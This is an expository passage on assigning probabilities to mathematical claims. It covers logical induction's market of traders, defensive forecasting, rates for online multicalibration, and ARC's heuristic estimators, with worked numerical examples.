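A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Kosoy thinks there is a strong intuitive case for giving a probability to "7614829 is prime", but doubts that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful one. She argues that a bet on the first claim has a known deadline, because direct testing settles it within a predictable time. An odd perfect number might exist but take extremely long to find, and if none exists, no amount of direct checking can confirm that. A proof would settle the bet only for someone certain that the axioms behind it are consistent, and nobody can know in advance whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find.

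Turning the sentence into a family of questions doesn't help. Suppose the question of size k is whether there is an odd perfect number with at most k digits. The answer is always no if no odd perfect number exists, and yes from some size onwards if one does. Either way, one of the two constant estimators, "always 0" or "always 1", is perfect for all large k, so any optimal estimator must approach that value. The problem of logical omniscience therefore returns, because under this theory a reasoner should be certain even though it has no way of knowing which answer to be certain of.

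P ≠ NP is also a single sentence, and Kosoy's theory gives it a probability only as part of a larger family of questions, which someone has to choose. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have since studied heuristic estimators, which are hypothetical algorithms that would estimate a single mathematical quantity from arguments about it.

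## Does logical induction give the same guarantee over time?

In the same year as Kosoy's paper, other MIRI researchers took an approach that doesn't need a family of questions. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that puts a probability on every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day while a theorem prover slowly settles some of the sentences. A reasoner that meets the paper's standard is called a logical inductor. As in Dawid's work, the tests pick out days in a sequence instead of cases in a population.

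### Sentences as shares

A logical inductor must buy and sell shares in every sentence at a price equal to the probability it states. Each share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every sentence with a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

Traders are programs that buy and sell shares to profit from mistakes in the prices. Each day a trader places an order, such as "buy 3 shares of A and sell 2 shares of B", which may depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones. Suppose A costs 60 cents and "not not A", which means the same thing, costs 70. A trader that buys a tenth of a share of A and sells a tenth of a share of "not not A" gains 1 cent whether A is true or false.

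Traders must write their orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Their orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. A plausible world is any assignment of true and false to the sentences that agrees with the prover's list so far and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The definition uses all plausible worlds because many of the trader's shares may concern unsettled sentences.

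For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share it buys after that earns a certain 50 cents, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover lists "A or B" but can never prove either A or B alone. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

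A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This relaxes the requirement, from an older argument for coherence, that a rational person never accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every Dutch book requires logical omniscience, because a bookmaker can construct one if the bookmaker knows a theorem that the reasoner doesn't. A logical inductor only has to avoid unlimited losses to traders with limited computing time.

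### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this criterion. Their construction has four steps.

1. List every polynomial-time trader. Trader number k starts trading on day k.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, for every whole number b, and scale down its orders so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
3. Combine all these budgeted traders into one, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The combined trader can lose at most $2 in total, and if any trader on the list exploits the market, so does the combined one.
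4. On each day n, find prices at which the combined trader's order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The combined trader's total gain can never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which adds up to $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

Step 4 needs the continuity requirement. If the combined trader orders 7 − 10p shares of a sentence at price p, it buys below 70 cents, sells above 70 cents, and does nothing at 70 cents. With many sentences, the order for each one may depend on the prices of all the others. We can define an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it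 can't gain.

The theorem shows that such prices exist but not how to find them. The algorithm finds close approximations by trying lists of fractional prices one by one until one works. To enforce the budgets, it also checks the plausible worlds, and 100 sentences with no known connections have about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give an overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. MIRI described the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

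### A trader's profit is a test result

Consider a sequence of claims that a program can write down efficiently, one for each day, where each claim is provable or disprovable. Let f_n be the price of the nth claim on day n, and let y_n be 1 if the claim is provable and 0 if it isn't. A trader who buys w_n shares of the nth claim pays w_n · f_n and eventually receives w_n · y_n. Over N days its profit is

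Σ_{n≤N} w_n · (y_n − f_n)

This is the test from multicalibration, with a sum over days instead of an average over a population. Buying makes money if the prices are too low on the days that the weights pick out, and selling makes money if they are too high.

Garrabrant and colleagues call a weighting "generable from the market" if a polynomial-time program can output, for each day, a continuous formula that computes the weight from the prices up to that day. For example, a weighting can represent a cell with soft edges by giving weight 1 to combinatorics claims priced between 75 and 85 cents, falling gradually to 0 at 70 and 90 cents, and giving weight 0 to every other claim. The theorems below therefore cover every group that a program can recognise in polynomial time.

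Write B_N for the weighted average error up to day N:

B_N = Σ_{n≤N} w_n · (f_n − y_n) / Σ_{n≤N} w_n

The weights lie between 0 and 1, and their sum must grow without limit.

| Theorem | Condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring calibration | The weights pick out prices between a and b | If the share of true claims converges, its limit is between a and b. Otherwise it comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often |
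| Recurring unbiasedness | Any weighting generable from the market | If B_N converges, its limit is 0. Otherwise it comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | Also, a program can work out the answer to each tested claim before the next tested claim comes up | B_N → 0 |
| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | Under every weighting generable from the market, the share of true claims tends to p | f_n → p |

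Calibration alone is easy to fake. Suppose a reasoner gives 80% to 100 claims and only 60 of them are true. It can still look calibrated by also giving 80% to 100 claims that it knows to be true, since 160 of the 200 claims are then true. Recurring unbiasedness rules out this trick as a long-run policy if an efficient program can pick out the claims that are certainly true, because the reasoner's probabilities for those claims would be 20 points too low.

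The guarantee is only "recurring" because traders have limited budgets. If the error stayed above zero by a fixed margin forever, a trader could exploit the market by selling. But the error may swing back and forth, and a trader has to bet before the claims settle. A trader with $10 at risk in unsettled claims has to wait for some of them to settle before betting more, and in the meantime the market may misprice thousands of claims.

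Feedback removes this problem. Let d(1), d(2), … be the days on which the weighting may be above zero. The theorem requires that a program can settle the claim for day d(n) in time proportional to d(n + 1). A trader can then learn the result of each bet before making the next one, so it could make unlimited profit from a lasting error in either direction.

The result on pseudorandom frequencies is stronger in one respect, because it determines the individual prices and not just their average. Suppose 10% of the claims are true under every weighting, but the market keeps pricing some of them below 8 cents. Selecting the days with those low prices is one such weighting, so 10% of the claims on those days are true. A trader who buys on those days gains at least 2 cents a share on average. The price must therefore be close to 10 cents on all but finitely many days.

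The standard example uses the digits of π. On day n, a trader has enough time to compute the nth digit, so the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" tends to 1 if the digit is a 7 and to 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) has too many digits to write down. If no efficient method can predict these digits, which nobody has proved, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to the claim that each is a 7 until it can work out the answer.

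### When thousands of claims share one answer

A reasoner can give the right probabilities and still look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every claim in a block is the same statement, that a certain late digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digit should give each claim a probability of 50%.

Suppose the first five answers are true, false, true, true and false:

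| Block size | Answer | Claims so far | True so far | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | False | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | True | 111 | 101 | 91% |
| 1,000 | True | 1,111 | 1,101 | 99% |
| 10,000 | False | 11,111 | 1,101 | 10% |

Each block is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so by the end of a block, its answer largely determines the share of true claims. That share is within 10 points of 50% on only 928 of the 11,111 days, or about 8%. The record contains only five independent answers, but an auditor who treated the claims as independent would calculate that the final 40-point gap is more than 80 standard errors, and would reject the forecaster.

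A reasoner who learns the first answer in a block should give the same answer to the rest, so one possible solution is to check conditional probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this approach because they want to know whether the probability of the nth claim itself is reasonable. Recovering that probability from conditional ones would mean combining up to 2^(n−1) possible histories, and small errors in each could add up to a useless result.

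The theorems still give some guarantees for this sequence. Recurring unbiasedness means that the average error keeps returning to about zero, as it does here whenever the share of true claims passes 50%. Unbiasedness from feedback means that the average error tends to zero for a tester who checks one claim, waits until a program could have worked out the answer, and only then checks another. For Ackermann digits, these waits soon become unimaginably long.

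The strongest guarantee comes from a version of the pseudorandomness theorem that uses only "patient" weightings. A patient weighting puts at most a fixed total weight on the days between n and some later day d(n), by which time a program could have settled the nth claim. This prevents any block, however large, from dominating the test. If half the claims are true under every patient weighting, the price of the nth claim tends to 50 cents. So a logical inductor learns the right price, even though an ordinary calibration plot would show a large error on most days.

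The difficulty comes from the delay in learning the answers. If the reasoner learned each answer before making its next forecast, it would be unsure only about the first claim in each block and could copy that answer for the rest.

### Randomise the forecasts or blur the tests

Most work on forecasting a sequence assumes that the forecaster learns each answer right after forecasting it, but allows an adversary to choose the answers. No deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated against every such adversary, so Foster and Vohra's method randomises its forecasts.

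Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, keep the forecasts deterministic and restrict the tests instead. In each round, a sceptic announces how many shares they would buy at every possible forecast. Write S(p) for the number at forecast p, with negative numbers for sales. The function S must be continuous. The forecaster then chooses p, and the sceptic gains

S(p) · (y − p)

If S(p) is zero for some p, the forecaster chooses that p and the sceptic gains nothing. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster says 100%, and the sceptic can't gain by buying shares at $1. If S is negative everywhere, the forecaster says 0%, and the sceptic can't gain by selling at $0. A continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero, so one of these three cases always holds, and the sceptic never makes money. Logical induction applies the same idea to many sentences at once, so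 it needs Brouwer's theorem.

The forecasts approach 50% against an adversary who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. It rains after every forecast of 49.9% and stays dry after every forecast of 50.1%, but a continuous test gives almost the same weight to both forecasts, so the errors cancel. Only a test that separates forecasts with perfect precision detects the miscalibration.

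The same adversary arises in arithmetic with a sentence stating that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. At 49 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy, while at 51 cents it is false and they should sell. According to MIRI, a logical inductor's prices for such sentences move extremely close to 50 cents, and no polynomial-time method can tell whether a given price is slightly above or slightly below.

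Defensive forecasting works without any knowledge of future outcomes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as bookkeeping that corrects past mistakes. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, the method forecasts 0% on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome. After T days, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But if rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, the method forecasts a 0% chance of rain on every rainy day and 100% on every dry day.

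Better forecasts require more demanding tests. Suppose a forecaster faces two tests, one with weight 1 − p and the other with weight p, so that they concentrate on low and high forecasts. Let A and B be the total weighted errors so far:

A = Σ (1 − p_t)(y_t − p_t), B = Σ p_t (y_t − p_t)

If A = 3 and B = −2, low forecasts have been too low and high ones too high. The defensive forecaster looks for the p at which these errors balance:

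3(1 − p) − 2p = 0, so p = 0.6

The value of A² + B² is now 13. It becomes about 13.08 if the next claim is true and about 13.19 if the claim is false. With this rule, A² + B² never grows by more than 1 in a round, so neither total can exceed √T after T rounds. The average error on each test is then at most 1/√T, or 1 percentage point after 10,000 rounds.

Perdomo and Recht prove the same kind of bound for any finite list of continuous tests, which can also depend on the case. They show that the forecasts then satisfy an online version of outcome indistinguishability for tests built from those in the list. This holds even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

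### How fast can online forecasts become multicalibrated?

Researchers usually define online multicalibration with sharp forecast levels, so the forecasts have to be partly random. After T rounds, the total error is the largest value, over all groups g, of

Σ_v | Σ_{t: f_t = v} g_t · (f_t − y_t) |

where g_t is 1 if round t belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Dividing by T gives the measure used earlier for a fixed population.

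*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this total must grow about as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case. Existing methods match this rate up to logarithmic factors, and for |G| groups their error also grows with √(log |G|). Calibration without groups is easier. Its best possible rate is unknown but lies between T^0.544 and slightly less than T^(2/3).

The table divides these totals by T and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first column of results is for cases from a fixed population.

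| Rounds | Calibration, fixed population | Calibration, adversary (lower bound) | Multicalibration, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 4.3 points | 10 points |
| 1 million | 0.1 points | 0.18 points | 1 point |
| 1 billion | 0.003 points | 0.008 points | 0.1 points |

An adversary makes calibration harder, but reaching an average multicalibration error of ε still takes about 1/ε³ rounds, the same as the number of cases needed from a fixed population.

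The T^(2/3) rate comes from a trade-off between rounding error and random variation. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability in each of a million rounds and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding can add an error of up to 1/m per round, or 1,000,000/m in total. Random variation also moves the total of the outcomes at each value away from its expectation by roughly the square root of the number of rounds at that value.

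| Forecast values (m) | Error from rounding | Error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

The best choice is about 100 values, the cube root of a million. A real forecaster doesn't know the true chances, but a minimax argument from game theory shows that some randomised strategy achieves the same rate without using them.

If only calibration is required, a forecaster can do slightly better than this honest strategy by moving its forecasts away from the true probabilities so that errors cancel. The proof of the lower bound for multicalibration uses three groups to prevent this. In each round, the adversary announces the true probability of heads and then tosses a coin with that probability. One group contains forecasts well above the announced probability, another contains forecasts well below it, and the third contains forecasts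 close to it. If the forecaster often moves its forecasts far from the announced probability, the errors add up in the first or second group. If it stays close, random errors from the coin tosses build up in the third.

These groups depend on the forecast. If the groups depend only on the case and their number k is fixed, a forecaster can run a separate calibration method for each of the 2^k possible combinations of groups, so the long-run rate is the same as for calibration. For 20 groups, that means about a million methods, each with its own record. The T^(2/3) limit applies again once the number of such groups grows roughly as (log T)³.

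A large collection also takes a long time to search. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking every group by using an online version of weak agnostic learning. In each round, the learner outputs a test that correlates with the forecaster's errors almost as well as the best rule in the collection. The method runs two copies of the learner for each forecast level, one for forecasts that are too high and one for those that are too low. Its total squared error grows as T^(1/3), which implies a total absolute error of at most about √(T · T^(1/3)) = T^(2/3). The guarantee holds even if the worst group differs at each forecast level.

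Average calibration error can fall faster on easier sequences, as *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows for yes-or-no outcomes. The gain can be much larger for questions with many possible answers. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) gives a worst-case rate of T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for the total error over T rounds, where d is the number of probabilities that the forecaster can choose freely. For a forecast of the next digit, d is 9, because the ten probabilities must add up to 1. Reaching an average error of 0.1 could then take about 10¹¹ rounds. But if the true chances never change, as with a fair ten-sided die, the same algorithm's total error grows only as √T, so about 100 rounds could be enough. The algorithm needs no advance information that the sequence is easy.

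### Why logical induction has no rate

Logical induction has no comparable error rate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero on each of the first million days, and the result would still meet the logical induction criterion. The criterion therefore can't limit the error after any given number of days, and no one can tell from a finite record of prices that a reasoner fails it.

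A particular algorithm could still have a known rate, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't give one for theirs. It might learn very slowly, because the trader at position n on its list can't start trading until day n. If the list is in order of program length, a trader that needs 1,000 bits of code can't start until around day 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and even then it has a tiny weight in the combined trader.

Another obstacle affects every logical inductor. The price of each provable sentence tends to $1, but no program can calculate how long this takes. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. Someone could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches at once:

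1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a margin and a day on which the price is further from $1 than the program's answer allows.

If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't provable, the price settles somewhere below $1, as Garrabrant and colleagues show, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always reveal whether the sentence is provable. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so the program can't exist.

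| | Online multicalibration | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | A chosen collection of groups, at each forecast level | Every continuous weighting that a polynomial-time program can write |
| When answers arrive | After each forecast | Possibly much later, or never |
| How it withstands an adversary | Random forecasts | Continuous tests |
| Average error after T claims | About T^(−1/3) in the worst case | No bound |

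Online multicalibration is therefore the more useful standard for a long run of claims with prompt answers, such as whether a computer search will find a counterexample by tomorrow. Logical induction also covers claims that may stay open for centuries. Unlike Kosoy's theory, it gives P ≠ NP a price every day, and that price eventually settles. But the logical induction criterion allows any price from $0 to $1 on a particular day, and it gives no way to tell whether the price has begun to settle.

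## Can an estimator that weighs arguments be held to this standard?

A logical inductor learns from experience by giving more influence to traders whose past bets succeeded. Mathematicians often rely instead on an argument about the particular question, even one that falls short of a proof. The heuristic estimators studied at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are meant to formalise this kind of reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at its value. It always returns a number, unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. Nobody has yet built a heuristic estimator that works for mathematics in general.

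*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each of these 20 digits could equally well be anything from 0 to 9, so the best guess for each is 4.5.

| Arguments received | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
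| A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| Also a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| Proofs for all 20 digits | 78 |

The first guess was 12 too high, but that doesn't make it a bad guess. The sum of 20 random digits has a standard deviation of about 13.

### Guesses that a later argument can overturn

Most heuristic arguments do more than compute part of the answer. Christiano, Neyman and Xu build theirs on the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, it can be used to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs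 below N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many.

The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimator would have given probability 1 to a false claim until someone pointed out the parity argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept this and write that the estimates "need not be calibrated". Their probabilities account for bad luck but not for the chance that a later argument will overturn the estimate.

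They ask instead for several kinds of coherence. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. If one of the arguments proves that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate should not be negative. These rules allow some poor estimators. Christiano and colleagues describe an algorithm that estimates how often a logic circuit outputs 1. It obeys the rules for sums and proofs, but its estimates change when someone adds an argument with no useful information.

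### An estimator's guess about its own guesses

To narrow the choice, Christiano and colleagues propose the principle of unpredictable errors, under which a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which someone who expects to raise an estimate after seeing new evidence should raise it now.

Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. The simplest formal version is iterated estimation, which requires that

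G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

whenever Π′ is part of Π. In the digits example, an estimator with no arguments should give 90 as its guess of what it would return after a proof about √101. It would in fact return 90.5, but nothing available beforehand shows whether the estimate will go up or down.

A second property, error orthogonality, requires that no other estimate predict the error either:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

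Here X is any other quantity, and Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π. Without this restriction, the condition would penalise an estimator for using a new argument. Suppose X is the digit for √101, the inner estimates use no arguments, and the outer one uses the proof that the digit is 5. The inner estimates are 90 for the sum and 4.5 for the digit, while the outer estimate of the sum is 90.5. The expression is then (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25 instead of zero, only because the outer estimate uses a proof that the inner ones lacked.

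A programmer might satisfy iterated estimation by having the estimator check whether its input has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, return G(Y | Π′) directly. The estimator would then satisfy the equation for every Y, even if its estimates of ordinary quantities were bad. Christiano and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator handles all expressions, but the equation doesn't guarantee that. They leave open whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to respect proofs.

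Both properties are also hard to use when searching for an estimator. Even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code, so they don't specify what the estimator should return for a simple sum or product.

### Average errors over many expressions

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version, which replaces the outer estimate with a real average. They borrowed the idea of multiaccuracy from research on algorithmic fairness. Choose a distribution D of expressions, and let f(Y) be the estimate of expression Y. The estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

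E_D[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

This is the multiaccuracy test for loan applicants, with expressions in place of people and any real number in place of the yes-or-no outcome. The weight is the predictor X, which can be anything computed from the expression. If X is always 1, the test checks the average error. An estimator is self-accurate if it passes the test with its own estimate as the weight. This is the degree-2 test from low-degree multicalibration.

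In their example, each expression has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table shows the results of three tests on several estimators.

| Estimate | Average error | Average of error × c₁ | Average of error × estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 2c₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3c₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
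| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | 0 | 0 | −18 | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate 3c₂ fails the test for c₁ because it ignores c₁, but its squared error is less than half that of 2c₁, which passes all three tests. So passing shows only that nobody can improve the estimate by adding a multiple of one of the chosen predictors, not that the estimate is good.

As with patching, a failed test shows how to improve the estimate. The best multiple of X to add has coefficient E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²], which is zero exactly when the estimate passes. For the estimate 3c₂, the best multiple of c₁ to add is 2c₁, which gives the exact answer.

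Least-squares regression meets the standard automatically, as it did in the example of the primes, because it already uses the best multiple of every predictor. Its estimate is a weighted sum of the predictors, so adding a multiple of the estimate can't reduce the squared error either, which makes it self-accurate. This suggests combining arguments by treating the estimate from each one as a predictor and merging them all by regression.

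### When two arguments overlap

Regression has to take account of how much the arguments overlap, which can be very hard to calculate. Christiano and colleagues show this for the average product of n correlated normal variables, each with mean zero. An old theorem gives this average as a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. For four variables,

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃

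where C₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and so on. Twenty variables have about 655 million pairings, and no efficient method is known for adding up all the terms.

An argument can give the value of part of the sum. For example, someone could split 20 variables into five blocks of four and multiply five short sums like the one above, which adds up 3⁵ = 243 of the terms at once.

Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Different terms are then uncorrelated, and each has a mean square of 1. The average product of two partial sums is therefore the number of pairings they share.

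With four variables, there are three terms. Suppose one argument computes the first two and another computes the last two. Each estimate omits one term, so its mean squared error is 1. Adding the two estimates counts the middle term twice, which also gives an error of 1. Regression gives each estimate a weight of 2/3 and cuts the error to 1/3, but finding those weights requires knowing that the estimates share one term.

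For large partial sums, Christiano and colleagues prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They start from a 3-SAT formula, which is a list of clauses that each involve three true-or-false variables, and build two partial sums from it:

1. The first sum has one pairing for every way to set the formula's variables. It is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor has two options, for true and false.
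2. The second sum has one factor per clause. Three variables can take eight combinations of values, and seven of them satisfy the clause, so each factor has seven options.
3. A pairing appears in both sums exactly when it represents a setting of the variables that satisfies every clause.

The number of shared pairings is therefore the number of solutions to the formula. Both sums have short descriptions, so a fast way to count their overlap would be a fast way to count solutions. The proof doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation of that hypothesis doesn't affect it.

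The proof rules out only efficient merges that are weighted sums of the two estimates. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient merge of any kind can be exactly accurate with respect to both estimates and itself.

### Is approximate accuracy enough?

Auditors of loan forecasts never ask for zero error, so it seems unfair to ask for it here. Christiano and colleagues also define approximate accuracy, which requires

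(E[(Y − f)X])² ≤ ε² · E[X²] · E[f²]

This means that the best correction using X has a root mean square at most ε times that of the estimate. To achieve this, they estimate the overlap between two partial sums by drawing random pairings from one and checking how many belong to the other. Drawing random covariances would take far too long, because the square of a product of 20 such covariances averages 1 but has a variance of about 3.5 billion.

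The method needs far more samples when the estimates are nearly redundant. The number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the estimates' correlation matrix. For two estimates, σ is 1 minus their correlation, so a correlation of 0.99 requires 100 million times as many samples as a correlation of zero.

With only two estimates, we can avoid this problem. Suppose the larger partial sum has a pairings, the smaller has b, and they share o. Using the larger one alone is accurate enough with respect to the smaller if

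b − o ≤ ε√(ab)

If this fails, the correlation o/√(ab) must be below 1 − ε, so σ is above ε and the sampling method is fast. An efficient merge therefore exists in both cases, and sampling can show accurately enough which case applies. Requiring only approximate accuracy removes the barrier for two arguments, even if exact accuracy can't be achieved.

It may not do so for larger collections. Three estimates can be nearly redundant even if no two are alike, for example if the third is close to the sum of the other two. Christiano and colleagues believe ridge regression, which penalises large weights, could handle these cases efficiently, but that the result might not be self-accurate. Without self-accuracy, a very noisy estimate can pass, because the tolerance grows with the size of the estimate. They leave open whether an efficient method can meet both requirements.

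### A negative estimate for a positive number

Even an easy merge can give absurd answers. Christiano and colleagues' other example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for every possible choice. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates for an n × n table:

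- Row estimate: multiply the row totals, then multiply by n!/nⁿ. This ignores the rule that the entries must be in different columns.
- Column estimate: do the same with the column totals. This ignores the rule about rows.
- Whole-table estimate: raise the total of all entries to the power n, then multiply by n!/n²ⁿ. This ignores both rules.

If the entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, regression can merge the three estimates exactly. For a 3 × 3 table, the merged estimate is about

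0.872 × (row + column) − 0.298 × whole table

Now take a table with 100 in one corner and 1 everywhere else.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| True permanent | 204 |
| Row estimate | 204 |
| Column estimate | 204 |
| Whole-table estimate | 10,368 |
| Regression | about −2,732 |
| Row × column ÷ whole table | about 4 |

Every entry is positive, so the permanent must be too, but the regression estimate is far below zero. Dividing every entry by 100 makes the table more typical of the distribution and leaves the sign unchanged. The regression is accurate on average over tables that mostly contain both positive and negative entries, which is little evidence that it is accurate on tables like this one.

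Christiano and colleagues prefer the last method for tables without negative entries. It starts with the whole-table estimate, multiplies by row ÷ whole table to account for the rule about rows, and then corrects for columns in the same way. It never gives a negative answer for such tables, but it fails the accuracy tests on every natural distribution they know of. In this example it is also about 50 times too low, so a sensible derivation doesn't guarantee a good estimate either.

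If the estimator only had to be approximately accurate, we could fix it by returning zero whenever the regression gives a negative answer for a positive table. Under the normal distribution, only about one 5 × 5 table in 34 million has all positive entries, so the fix barely changes any average. But the tests would also allow many worse answers for those tables. Making positive tables a separate group hardly helps, because the tolerance is so loose for rare groups. With ε = 0.01, the average error within this group could be 58 times the typical size of the estimates.

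### Who picks the distribution?

Christiano and colleagues concluded that the objective approach was unlikely to succeed, partly because of the trouble with merging and the negative estimates. They thought perhaps its greatest limitation was that the choice of distribution seemed arbitrary. In the earlier example, 3c₂ has no average error only because c₁ averages zero. If c₁ averaged 1, the same estimate would be 2 too low on average. The sum of digits from √101 to √120 could also belong to many families of expressions, and nothing in the sum determines which to use. This is the reference class problem again, and Kosoy's estimators face it too, because someone has to choose a family of questions for them.

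How much this matters depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know how well a system estimates a set of quantities already has a distribution, and can run these tests on any estimator, including one that weighs arguments. ARC wanted a rule for what one set of arguments implies about one expression, which an average over other expressions can't supply. Christiano and colleagues still thought a good estimator should have unpredictable errors, but they had no formal version of this that satisfied them.

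### Competing with random samples

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the organisation previously had no benchmark for deciding when its methods were good enough. It now compares them with random sampling, the usual way to estimate a program's average output.

Let M(c, x) be the output of a program with two inputs, and let μ(c) be its average over random x for a given c. The matching sampling principle conjectures that for every type of program there is an estimator G that, given a short explanation of the particular program, satisfies

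E_c[(G(c) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and the estimator may take only about as long as running those samples. For example, if ε is 0.1, it has to do as well as averaging 100 samples in about the same time. Kosoy's estimators are compared with every efficient estimator, but this one is compared only with sampling.

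The new criterion averages over c, so it again depends on a distribution. ARC needs the distribution because, if the estimator had to answer only one question, the explanation could just state the answer. Requiring accuracy for every c would be too strict, since c might encode an arbitrary program that the explanation doesn't cover. So the new criterion also allows large errors in individual cases, as long as they are rare enough.

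ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, the estimator must work from the structure of the program and may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of estimating the average of a function over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. The function is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Suppose 1,000 of the numbers are tested, and 540 give +1 and 460 give −1. Sampling then gives an estimate of 80/1,000 = 0.08. A mechanistic estimator might presume that the values are unrelated and average zero, so that the tested values are no evidence about the rest. Its estimate is 80/2³⁰, or less than one ten-millionth. If the presumption is right, the true average is typically around 0.00003 from zero, so the mechanistic estimate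 is much closer to it than the sampling estimate.

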